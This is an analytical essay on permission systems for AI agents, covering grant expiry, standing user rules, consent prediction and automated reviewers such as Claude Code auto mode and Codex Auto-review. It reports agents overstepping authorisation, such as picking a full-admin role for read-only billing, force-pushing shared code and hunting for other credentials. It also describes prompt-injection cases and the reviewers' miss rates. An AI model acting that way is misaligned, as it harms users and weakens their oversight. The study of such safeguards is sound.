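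Automatic expiry would fix this without requiring her to remember. Android phones have been able to do something similar since 2020, taking back sensitive permissions from apps the user hasn't opened for a few months. But that rule, like Google's limit on unused refresh tokens, would rarely affect an agent that checks her mail every morning.

Tracking each permission separately would be better. If the agent reads mail daily but hasn't sent any for 30 days, the permission to send could lapse while the permission to read remains. For a task with a clear end, such as a conference, the system could set permissions to expire when the task ends.

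An expiry date that comes too early also causes problems. If the airline cancels the flight home, the lecturer's agent needs access just when she has little time to grant it again. A few extra days would add little risk here, since leaving a narrow permission open for a week is much less risky than leaving a whole mailbox open for years.

### When the model asks for the wrong access

Most of these systems depend on a model to work out what the task needs, and the model can be wrong. Zhu and colleagues gave five models a plan and asked them to choose the smallest set of scopes that would allow the plan to run. Proprietary models such as GPT-5 found that set in 70% to 83% of cases, and open models in 20% to 34%.

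Newer models do better in some respects. Xu asked six leading models to choose from lists of grants that were all sufficient for a task, though some were larger than necessary. The models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% they chose one that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's measures of risk, such as how many operations the grant allowed. Xu's test was also easier, because the models only had to choose from a list and could not leave out anything the task required.

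*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading models both left out permissions that a task required and included sensitive ones that it didn't. Telling such models to grant less might reduce the excess, but it would probably also make them leave out more of what the task needs.

A solver avoids some of these mistakes because it always finds the narrowest scopes for the plan it receives, but it can't check whether the plan is right. If hostile text in an email persuades the agent to add "delete this message" to its plan, the solver will correctly determine that the agent needs full mail access and ask the user for it. Zhu and colleagues give almost exactly this example and expect the user to notice and refuse, which is optimistic given how rarely Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands.

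A better safeguard is to set the maximum access before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents. A model predicts what access the task requires without seeing the project's files or any tool output, and software turns that prediction into a limit for the whole task. Text the agent reads later can't raise the limit. For the lecturer's trip, the system would set the limit from her request alone, and she didn't ask the agent to delete mail.

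The ceiling makes needs that arise mid-task a problem again, because the reference to an invoice in another thread is also in text an outsider wrote. The system can't safely treat that text as permission to open the other thread. It can ask the lecturer, preferably by having her select the invoice herself, so that a mistake would give access to only one message. Her request could also contain hostile text if she pastes in something from a website. *Authorization Architectures* warns that a manipulated prompt can lead a system to request broader access than the user intended.

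### When narrow access gets in the way

People may remove restrictions that stop them from getting their work done. Agents completed about 40% fewer tasks with AC4A than without it, which gives users a good reason to switch it off. A user who did so would have less protection than if she had started with a looser policy and kept it on.

Small errors in a policy can add up to this kind of failure. If a policy allows 95% of the calls a task needs, and its mistakes are independent, only about 60% of ten-call tasks will run without a wrongful refusal (0.95^10). An agent can sometimes find another way to finish, which may be why agents using Progent completed no fewer tasks overall, even though it refused about one needed call in ten. Designers should measure how many tasks people can still complete, as well as how many attacks a restriction blocks. *Authorization Architectures* recommends also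 counting wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users.

Zhu and colleagues kept their permissions fairly coarse because they feared users would approve detailed requests without reading them. In their design, an agent with permission to send Slack messages can message anyone in the workspace. They could have limited the permission to one recipient, but the user might then have had to approve every new recipient.

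The trade-off is less severe when the narrow choice takes no extra work. Sandboxes and file pickers reduce both access and the number of prompts. The narrower location option in Android 10 reduced access without adding a prompt. Michael and Roesner found that such combinations are still hard to achieve for agents. None of the 21 research systems they reviewed had all three of low user effort, formally defined policies and predictable enforcement.

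If the system blocks the lecturer's agent from sending a message to the hotel, it could offer to add the hotel as a recipient for this trip. If the only way to send the message is to turn off all restrictions, she may do that and never turn them back on.

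## Rules that users set in advance

A standing rule is a decision made in advance that applies to a class of later actions. Letting an agent message the hotel for the length of one trip is a small example. Systems with such rules usually offer three choices. "Allow" lets the agent act without asking, "ask" brings up a permission prompt each time, and "never" blocks the action.

Rules set in advance are attractive because one considered decision can replace many hurried ones. Suppose the lecturer's agent would ask about sending email 50 times a month, and she would spend 10 seconds on each prompt, for a total of more than eight minutes. If she instead spends two minutes deciding on a single rule, she thinks about the question twelve times as long as she would for any one prompt and still saves more than six minutes. She also decides before repetition has dulled her attention, and before an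 agent controlled by hostile text can give her a persuasive reason to agree.

On the other hand, she has to set a rule before seeing the cases it will cover. Phone users had the same difficulty when one answer about their location covered every later use of it. The rule also saves her later decisions only if she chooses "allow" or "never". If she chooses "ask", she will still get all 50 prompts.

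### Commands, consequences and sentences

Coding agents mostly use rules about commands. In Codex, a rule sets a decision for every command that starts with particular words. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex applies the strictest decision when several rules match. But if a rule leaves out the decision, Codex treats the decision as "allow", which is the opposite of a fail-safe default.

Software can check a rule like this exactly, but the user has to know what the command does. Gmail offers developers an operation called "batchModify", and few people would guess from the name that it can remove a thousand messages from an inbox at once.

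In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) instead tried rules about consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. A single "never delete" rule could cover mail, files and calendars, as long as the software can identify which tools delete things.

To test whether a model could work this out, Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 read each tool's name, description and list of inputs. Three people had separately labelled 120 tools, chosen to include many ambiguous and high-stakes ones. The table shows how often the model and three simpler methods agreed with their labels.

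| Method | Every action label right | Main action right |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Matching keywords | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Broad read, write and admin scopes | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Copying the most similar tool's labels | 43.3% | 45.8% |

Yan had used 20 of these tools to refine the model's instructions. The model got every action label right for 69.0% of the other 100.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. If a user bans deletion and has ten tools that can delete things, there is a 78% chance that at least one gets past the ban (1 − 0.86^10), assuming the errors are independent. Ordinary tools are probably easier to classify than the ones Yan tested. But when the model classified ten difficult tools repeatedly, its action labels for five of them changed.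 Yan did not test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

Users of dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched in September 2026, can write rules as ordinary sentences. Dots keep working between conversations, each on its own cloud computer. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a feature called Custom Rules for setting preferences. KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT’s Dots Reach Plus and the UK*, which calls it Custom Instructions, gives the example of letting a dot draft emails if it checks with the user before sending them. Digital Matters' *How to Set Up a ChatGPT Dot* (2026) and Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* both advise people to set rules before they give a dot real work.

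A rule like this is easy to write, but it is only an instruction, like the one the lecturer typed, unless something outside the model enforces it. Alongside Custom Rules, OpenAI lists a separate check that happens before dots act, and KBY Technologies reports that dots hand control back to the user for sensitive steps such as moving money. If that separate check relies on another model, a user's rule is only as dependable as that model's interpretation of it.

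### One day under three designs

On August 4 and 5, 2026, Yan tested whether standing rules protect ordinary users. The 113 participants, all adults in the United States who did not work in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of sorting email, travelling to the airport and finishing plans for a trip. The agent proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested.

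Each participant used one of three designs:

- In the first, they approved or refused every action.
- In the second, a model had reviewed the actions. It let eight run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four kinds of consequence. Five required actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell under none of them and ran automatically.

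| | Approve everything | Model review | User's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that people who set rules in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 percentage points less than the model-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in all three groups.

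The rules reduced the number of prompts, but writing them took about 30 seconds, so participants did not reliably save time over a single day. If they had kept the same rules for a similar second day, they would have spent about 45 seconds less on that day than people who approved everything.

The 35 people with rules wrote 140 in total, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four kinds of consequence.

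Most of the overreach actions therefore triggered prompts to the participants. There were 245 of these actions, seven for each of the 35 participants. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The remaining 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. In total, 148 overreach actions ran, 90% of them because a participant had just approved them.

The next table shows how often people approved each action when they saw a prompt for it.

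| Overreach action | Approve everything | Model review | User's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
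| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

If the people with rules had answered these prompts as the approve-everything group did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group. The difference between the groups therefore came from how people answered the prompts, and the rules themselves did almost no harm.

### Why people with rules approved more

Part of the gap may come from who saw the prompts. People who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about bank transactions, and they were presumably the most likely to refuse them. But this can't explain much, because the gap only narrows from 26 points among prompts alone to 20 points when the actions that rules settled automatically are included. On that count, 60.4% of the overreach went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40.3% in the approve-everything group.

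Tiredness is an unlikely explanation too, because people with rules answered seven fewer prompts than people who approved everything. They also spent slightly longer on each prompt, about nine seconds compared with about eight, so they don't seem to have hurried.

They may have found the prompts reassuring. Someone who has told an agent to ask before spending money, and then sees it ask, has evidence that it follows her rules. She may then trust it with the lounge pass, although the prompt isn't evidence that she needs one. Writing the rules may also have changed the question people considered. Someone who has just been thinking about spending in general might ask herself whether $12 is a reasonable amount, when the useful question is whether she asked for travel insurance. Yan's data can't separate these possibilities, but an experiment could if it gave some participants identical rules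 written by someone else.

Another explanation is that many of the approvals were fine. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, but a person who reads "$12 travel insurance" and presses "Allow" has authorised the purchase. In the approve-everything group, 88% let the agent call the airport, which most people would probably consider helpful. Yan also measured how well the outcomes matched preferences participants had stated before the task. The rules group scored about three points lower than the model-review group on this measure, which could easily be chance. So rules did not help by the participants' own standard, but they did not clearly do harm either.

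That standard also has problems. Participants saw 56 prompts for overreach actions of a kind they had earlier said the agent should never take, and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details, but nearly half of the people with rules approved at least one such action. They also felt as much in control as everyone else, so they would have had little reason to suspect that their rules weren't protecting them.

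### How far the result reaches

The confidence intervals are so wide because the groups were small. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, but only 16 of the first 94 usable participants were in the rules group, so Yan recruited 19 more for that group alone. The later recruits could differ from the earlier ones, but the result does not depend on them. Among the first 94, people with rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than people who approved everything.

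The imbalance in group sizes is a little worrying. If people were equally likely to be assigned each design, a split as uneven as 34, 44 and 16 would occur less than once in 500 attempts. The assignment may not have been equal, or people may have given up more often when they had to write rules, which would make those who remained an unusual group. The analysis includes only people who finished, so either is possible.

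The day was scripted, with no real money or messages at stake, and it lasted about eleven minutes, so nobody had time to learn from a bad rule and change it. Yan's reviewer could pass an action to the participant but never block one, so the model-review group didn't test automated review as Anthropic uses it. Because the experiment compared three whole designs, it can't establish whether the difference came from participants writing the rules themselves, the timing of the rules, or their breadth.

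### Stating a preference and committing to it

Yan attributes the weak protection to a gap between preference and commitment. A participant can know how she feels about an agent reading her messages and still not want to commit to a rule for every future case.

The answers people gave before the task support this. Each participant judged two examples for each of the four consequences, giving 140 pairs of answers. In 66 pairs, the two answers differed. For instance, a participant might let the agent pay a small necessary fee but never let it buy an optional extra. "Ask" is a sensible rule in such cases, and 53 of these pairs led to it. In 22 pairs, the participant gave the same firm answer both times, either "allow" or "never". Only half of these led to the matching rule, and nearly all the rest led to "ask".

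Some of this reluctance was wise. The simulated day included a $35 ride to the airport that the task required and a lounge pass that it didn't. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride, and an "allow" rule would have let the agent buy both. Only "ask" let users approve the ride and refuse the pass, and the same was true for sending and deleting. The broad categories therefore partly explain the large number of "ask" rules. People in the data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues also preferred to decide about their finances case by case.

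Private information was different, because both actions that accessed it were overreach. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for it. If all of them had, their rules would have blocked 54.3% of the overreach instead of 39.6%, without blocking any required action. But participants didn't know what would come up that day, and they had some reason to hesitate. The agent's first task was to search the inbox for trip confirmations. Yan did not count this as accessing private information, but a participant might well have expected "never" to prevent it.

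A person who chooses "ask" has to pay attention to the prompts later, and what happened to Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts suggests that this is hard. Yan suggests that before people choose "ask", interfaces should show them examples of the actions that would trigger prompts and an estimate of how many prompts to expect. If the lecturer learned that "ask" would interrupt her 50 times a month, she might look for a narrower rule.

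### Rules written to stop the prompts

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one "allow" rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, by June 2026. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules permit almost anything. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that runs a general-purpose programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is broader than it looks, because it allows whatever code the program contains. If both figures are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. If they are shares of only the people with rules, about half did.

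Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. Some of these sessions may have run in a sandbox, where skipping prompts is much less risky.

Yan's participants rarely chose "allow", while about half of these users did. The groups differ in many ways, including their technical knowledge, but the timing probably matters a great deal. Yan's participants wrote their rules before seeing any prompts. A programmer usually writes one after approving similar commands dozens of times, when she mainly wants to get on with her work and isn't thinking carefully about whether to allow Python. With an approval rate of 97%, she also has little reason to think that an "allow" rule will change what happens.

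Rules about consequences might help here, because "run my tests, but never delete anything outside this folder" is closer to what the programmer means. Software can't check such a rule from the command alone, but a sandbox could enforce the limit on deletion. Anthropic now ignores the broadest "allow" rules when its automated reviewer is on, because they would let commands skip the review.

### Turning one decision into a rule

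Software can also suggest a rule when it asks the user for approval. Codex may do this, and OpenAI tells people to review the suggested rule carefully before accepting it.

The difficulty is that one decision fits many rules. Suppose the lecturer approves an email to the conference organisers about her arrival time. She might be happy for the agent to send:

- any email to that address;
- any email to someone involved in the conference;
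- any email about travel;
- any email at all.

Her answer is consistent with all four. The broader the rule, the more prompts it saves and the more likely it is to cover something she would have refused. *Janus*, a system Brigham and colleagues presented in July 2026 for testing ways to involve users in an agent's permissions, includes an assistant that turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan's summary of the results, a rule that suited one case might not fit a later one. Brigham and colleagues tested this with simulated users, so we don't yet know how often real people would notice a poor fit before accepting the rule.

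Suggesting a rule alongside a permission prompt also loses much of the advantage of deciding in advance, because the lecturer wants the email sent and a button offering fewer interruptions is tempting. The software could instead suggest the rule later, after she has approved several similar requests. Yan proposes something like this for messages. After repeated approvals for one recipient, the software would suggest allowing messages to that person, but would still require approval for messages to anyone new. Such a rule matches what the lecturer has already approved, and she can easily see its limits.

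### Which rules people can write well

A standing rule works best when the user can set it without knowing what future tasks will involve, and when software can check it without interpreting anything. A spending cap meets both conditions. The lecturer knows roughly how much she can afford to lose, and a payment service can enforce the cap by comparing two numbers.

Caps limit losses but don't reliably separate wanted purchases from unwanted ones. In Yan's simulated day, a limit of $30 per payment would have blocked the $35 ride and allowed the insurance and the lounge pass, which cost less. A limit of $35 for the whole day would have worked if the agent had booked the ride first. But in one of the two orders Yan used, the insurance came first, and buying it would have left $23, too little for the ride.

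Absolute bans can separate wanted from unwanted actions better if they are narrow. "Never send or publish information" would have stopped the agent from accepting a dinner invitation the user wanted to accept, while "never post publicly" would have blocked only the unwanted announcement about her trip. Adding bans on permanent deletion, reading bank records and reading private messages would have blocked four of the seven overreach actions in total, and probably none of the required ones. Such a list is much easier to write after seeing the actions, but many people could say in advance that they never want an assistant to announce that they are away from home.

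A ban of this kind would not have dealt with the airport call, the insurance or the lounge pass, because whether those were acceptable depended on what the user had asked for that day. So a rule written in advance would have to be very strict or leave the decision until later.

People can also use bans that somebody else has written. Codex lets a company's administrators impose restrictive command rules on all employees. Claude Code's automated reviewer is designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to outsiders, and companies can add their own bans. An expert then has to get the rule right only once, and an impatient employee can't loosen it. A university could forbid every agent on its accounts from forwarding students' messages, which would protect students who had no say in the lecturer's choices.

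Even a simple ban needs a clear definition of what it covers. If the lecturer forbids permanent deletion, the agent could still replace her only draft with a blank document, unless the software counts that as deletion.

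## Letting software make the permission decision

Suppose the lecturer's agent wants to add travel insurance to her booking. Software could decide for her in two ways. It could predict her answer, which is probably yes if she bought insurance on her last four trips. Or it could judge the action by checking whether she authorised the purchase and how much harm it could do. In that case it would probably refuse the purchase, because she asked only for a flight and a room.

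Software that predicts the user's permission choices succeeds whenever it matches what she would have clicked, even if she would have clicked carelessly. Software that evaluates the agent's actions can stop something she would have approved by reflex. But it applies general rules with little information about her, so it may also block something she wants.

### Predicting the user's answer

Wu and colleagues built a predictor from the answers in their data-sharing study. It first uses collaborative filtering, a method common in film recommendations. If two people have answered most requests alike, one person's answer to a new request is a good guess at the other's. A language model then makes the final prediction using the most confident of these guesses, the user's past decisions, and a short description of her that includes her age range, education and attitude to privacy.

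The predictor matched 85.1% of people's decisions. Allowing every request would have matched 69.3%, because people chose to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions. The predictor therefore made about half as many errors. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate, but they covered only 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the other three quarters.

With no past answers from the user, it was 66.9% accurate, slightly worse than allowing everything. Its accuracy rose to 77.7% once it had the user's answers to one to four queries.

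The predictor was most accurate on data where mistakes matter least. It was right every time about hobbies, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details, mostly because it withheld details that people were willing to share. Withholding data is safer than oversharing it, but an agent without card details can't complete tasks such as booking a flight. Overall, the predictor would have shared 15.2% of the data that people had said never to share.

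The test also left out the answers that would have been hardest to predict. It counted only "always share" and "never share", but more than half of the answers in the study were requests for the assistant to check again next time. Someone who gives that answer wants to decide for herself, so a predictor that decides for her overrides the one preference she stated, even if it predicts her next answer correctly.

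### When the predictor learns bad habits

A predictor that learns from people's answers also learns their mistakes. Wu and colleagues scored their predictor against participants' own decisions, not against what the tasks needed. If a user has always let her agent share data that its tasks didn't need, an accurate predictor will keep allowing it.

The problem is worse with coding agents. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a program that approved everything would predict their answers with 97% accuracy. A program that perfectly predicted the answers of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment would have approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

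Prediction could also make a user's habits harder to change. If the software counts a decision as correct because she never reversed it, an early mistake becomes part of the history it learns from, and she sees fewer prompts that might make her reconsider.

One remedy would be for the software to learn from answers closer to what the user accepts on reflection. It could show her a week of the agent's activity, ask which actions she would have refused, and give these answers more weight than her clicks in the middle of a task. Another would be to predict her decisions only where mistakes would do little harm. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving out types of data on which people disagree a lot, and they present the predictor as a proof of concept that users could correct and overrule.

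### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode judges the action instead of predicting the user's answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the design as it stood in March. When the agent proposes an action, the software takes these steps:

1. It allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and those that the user's own narrow rules permit.
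2. It allows edits to files in the project folder, since the user can review these through version control, which records changes to the code.
3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services, to a model that serves as a fast filter. The filter answers yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
4. If the filter objects, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.
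5. If the model still objects, the software blocks the action and tells the agent why, so that it can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and returns to the user.

The reviewer has more than 20 default rules against actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside and skipping safety checks. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. Under its instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the running job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation, because that job may belong to a colleague. The reviewer should also stop an agent that searches for other credentials after a login fails, much as happened at the start of the PocketOS deletion.

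The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. A compromised agent therefore can't win approval by writing a persuasive reason, as it might with a person. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer also did better without this text. But the reviewer can't always check the agent's grounds for an action. If the agent cancels a job by number, for instance, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up.

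A reviewer can also catch an agent that is granting too much access. In a case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

### What the reviewer misses

The table shows the error rates that Anthropic published in March. The ordinary actions came from its employees' work. The overeager actions were real cases in which the agent tried to do more than an employee had authorised, and the attempts to leak data were artificial.

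| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The slower check accounts for most of the misses. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, so the slower check must have allowed roughly another 10% that the filter had caught. But it also cut false alarms by a factor of about 20.

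The software could instead prompt the user whenever the two stages disagree, but this would help very little. If 1 action in 2,000 is dangerous and the March rates apply, the stages would disagree about roughly 16,200 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones in every 200,000. About one prompt in 1,600 would then be for a dangerous action, compared with one in 2,000 if the software prompted her for every action. Among the actions that both stages flag for blocking, about one in eleven would be dangerous, which would give her a much better reason to read those prompts.

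In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had authorised. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed changes to shared code. The reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared record of the code's history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

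The reviewer was failing to check whether consent was specific, and stricter rules would not easily fix this. People give vague instructions because exact ones take effort. When Anthropic tried a version that saw the agent's actions but not the user's messages, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. If the lecturer writes "sort out my hotel", a reviewer has to let the agent move her booking by a day without letting it cancel a room she can't get back.

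Anthropic has changed the reviewer since March. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about the systems it protects. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so the 7% can't be compared with the 17% for overeager actions.

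### Comparing real sessions

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison covers May and June 2026 and includes only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and these figures count scores of 7 or more. Manual sessions also had a higher rate of harm at every other severity level tested.

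The reviewer may well have caused some of this gap, but selection could explain much of it. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so the people who used it had chosen it. In March, Anthropic had told users that auto mode should not replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed this advice approved actions by hand on live systems, where an agent can do harm that scores 7 or more.

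The flagging could also create a gap by itself. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and serious harm occurs in six sessions of each. If the safety systems flag 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode. The systems might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode because the agent does more in each one.

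However, longer sessions also give an agent more chances to do damage. If auto mode sessions were longer, the reviewer may have reduced the harm per action by more than it appears from the figures.

A fairer comparison would assign the mode at random, or at least look at people who never chose one. Anthropic changed the default in August, so it could compare the rate of serious harm for the same users before and after the change, counting all sessions, whether flagged or not.

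### Reviewers in Codex and dots

OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to Codex in April 2026, but the agent works inside a sandbox and the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have prompted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

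Codex's reviewer approves about 99% of requests, an even higher share than Claude Code's users approve, but it denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions in OpenAI's tests.

Codex's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it usually gets the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls, and it can look things up itself. This should help it judge whether the agent has good grounds for an action, but it also exposes the reviewer to text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI warns that Auto-review can make mistakes and doesn't guarantee security. Trębacz and colleagues add that it isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

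Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test both products. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile text in what the agent read. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The test is better evidence that Claude models resist hostile text than that Anthropic's reviewer catches it. Even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models on average, so there were few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 19.03% with full access and no reviewer, so the combination of sandbox and reviewer in Codex seems to have prevented about two thirds of the successful attacks. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

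OpenAI lists a separate check for dots. Users also choose what their dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

### What independent tests found

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode soon after its launch. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. While working on these requests, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

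Part of the reason is that 36.8% of all the actions were of a kind that auto mode allows without review. But the reviewer also did no better than chance on the 160 actions it reviewed, blocking 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues point out that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 17%, because they made their test cases ambiguous on purpose. They also had to decide what each vague request permitted, and some users would have decided differently. Still, the result fits Anthropic's explanation of the reviewer's misses. The reviewer seems to work well when an action's danger is enough to decide the matter, but poorly when the answer depends on what the user meant. The test dates from April, so its results may not apply to the current version.

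Researchers have since had trouble testing auto mode on its own. Sharma and colleagues had to measure it inside Claude Code, because Anthropic hasn't released its source, and they could score only the calls the agent proposed. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares auto mode with several other reviewers, but it uses an OpenAI model to make auto mode's decisions, so its results may not match the product people use. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on hostile text. In the meantime, he prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

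That preference makes sense even if the reviewer is good. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) warns about scheduled tasks that run with every connected credential while a model, not a person, approves their actions. A reviewer that misses 10% of dangerous actions is much less worrying when the agent holds one narrow credential than when it holds every connected credential.

### Whether review counts as consent

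The best argument that automated review is a form of consent is that it resembles ordinary delegation. If the lecturer lets her department's administrator approve small expenses for her, she consents to the arrangement without seeing each bill. If she turns on automated review knowing roughly what it blocks and how often it fails, she consents in much the same way.

However, this applies only to people who chose the arrangement. Someone whose sessions start in auto mode because the company changed the default has agreed to much less, even if a notice told her about the change. Leaving a setting unchanged is weak evidence that someone chose it, as pre-ticked boxes on cookie banners showed.

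Choosing automated review doesn't mean consenting to every action it allows. The reviewer estimates whether the user has authorised an action, and it can be wrong. The user who wanted the agent to clean up a PR did not agree to lose the shared history just because a model classified that action as authorised. If the company cited the reviewer's approval as proof that she had agreed, it would be using its own mistake as evidence.

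Even a correct prediction that a user would agree is not consent. A neighbour who is sure you would lend him your car still has to ask before taking it. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would agree, but only because they can't ask her. An agent can ask its user, who will usually be annoyed at worst.

Automated review is better understood as a safety device. A fuse protects a house without asking the owner, and people judge it by how often it fails and how often it cuts the power for no reason. Automated review can likewise be valuable without asking the user, so it can prevent more harm than prompts without being any better as consent. Its miss rate is therefore the most important fact about it.

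One objection to using an automated reviewer is that it replaces consent in practice, because the user no longer sees the prompts. For most coding prompts this loses little, since approving by reflex was hardly consent anyway. But a prompt also lets a user refuse something harmless that she doesn't want. A reviewer that checks for destructive or irreversible actions isn't designed to stop an email in the wrong tone or a hotel booking far from the conference. Unlike an unwanted code edit, which a programmer can usually undo, an email can't be taken back once it is sent.

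Automated review can replace many individual approvals, but not the user's decisions about what the agent is for, which accounts it may use and how much it may spend. A company that stops asking the user about everything else should accept more responsibility when its reviewer fails, because it chose the reviewer and can measure the mistakes, while she may only hear about the ones that hurt her.

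### Defaults and the vendor's interest

Automated review has spread quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for one type of plan. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already set a different default. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps the next week, on the same plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode is available to users on every provider, and the starting mode depends on how they run Claude Code.

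The move to the Claude apps is the larger step, because it brings automated review to people who have never approved a shell command. Anthropic says it tested auto mode before the change, but its published figures cover only Claude Code. A reviewer that detects a dangerous deletion in a code project may be worse at detecting an email that would embarrass its sender.

Codex sends approval requests to the user unless she turns on Auto-review, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (May 2026). OpenAI turns on Auto-review in its own Codex set-up, but also requires the sandbox and limits which websites the agent can reach.

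Companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to reduce interruptions, since an agent that never waits can do more work and its user may buy more usage. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because keen users are more likely to turn it on. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the reviewer's extra computation, which removes one reason to turn auto mode off.

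The company also decides how many dangerous actions to let through in order to avoid false alarms. In March, Anthropic chose a setup that missed 17% of overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. The filter alone would have missed 6.6% and blocked 8.5%. Anthropic's choice was probably good for most programmers, who would soon abandon a reviewer that blocked one ordinary action in twelve, but a hospital might reasonably prefer the stricter setting. The company gains from each interruption it avoids, while the user, or someone whose data she holds, bears most of the loss when a dangerous action gets through.

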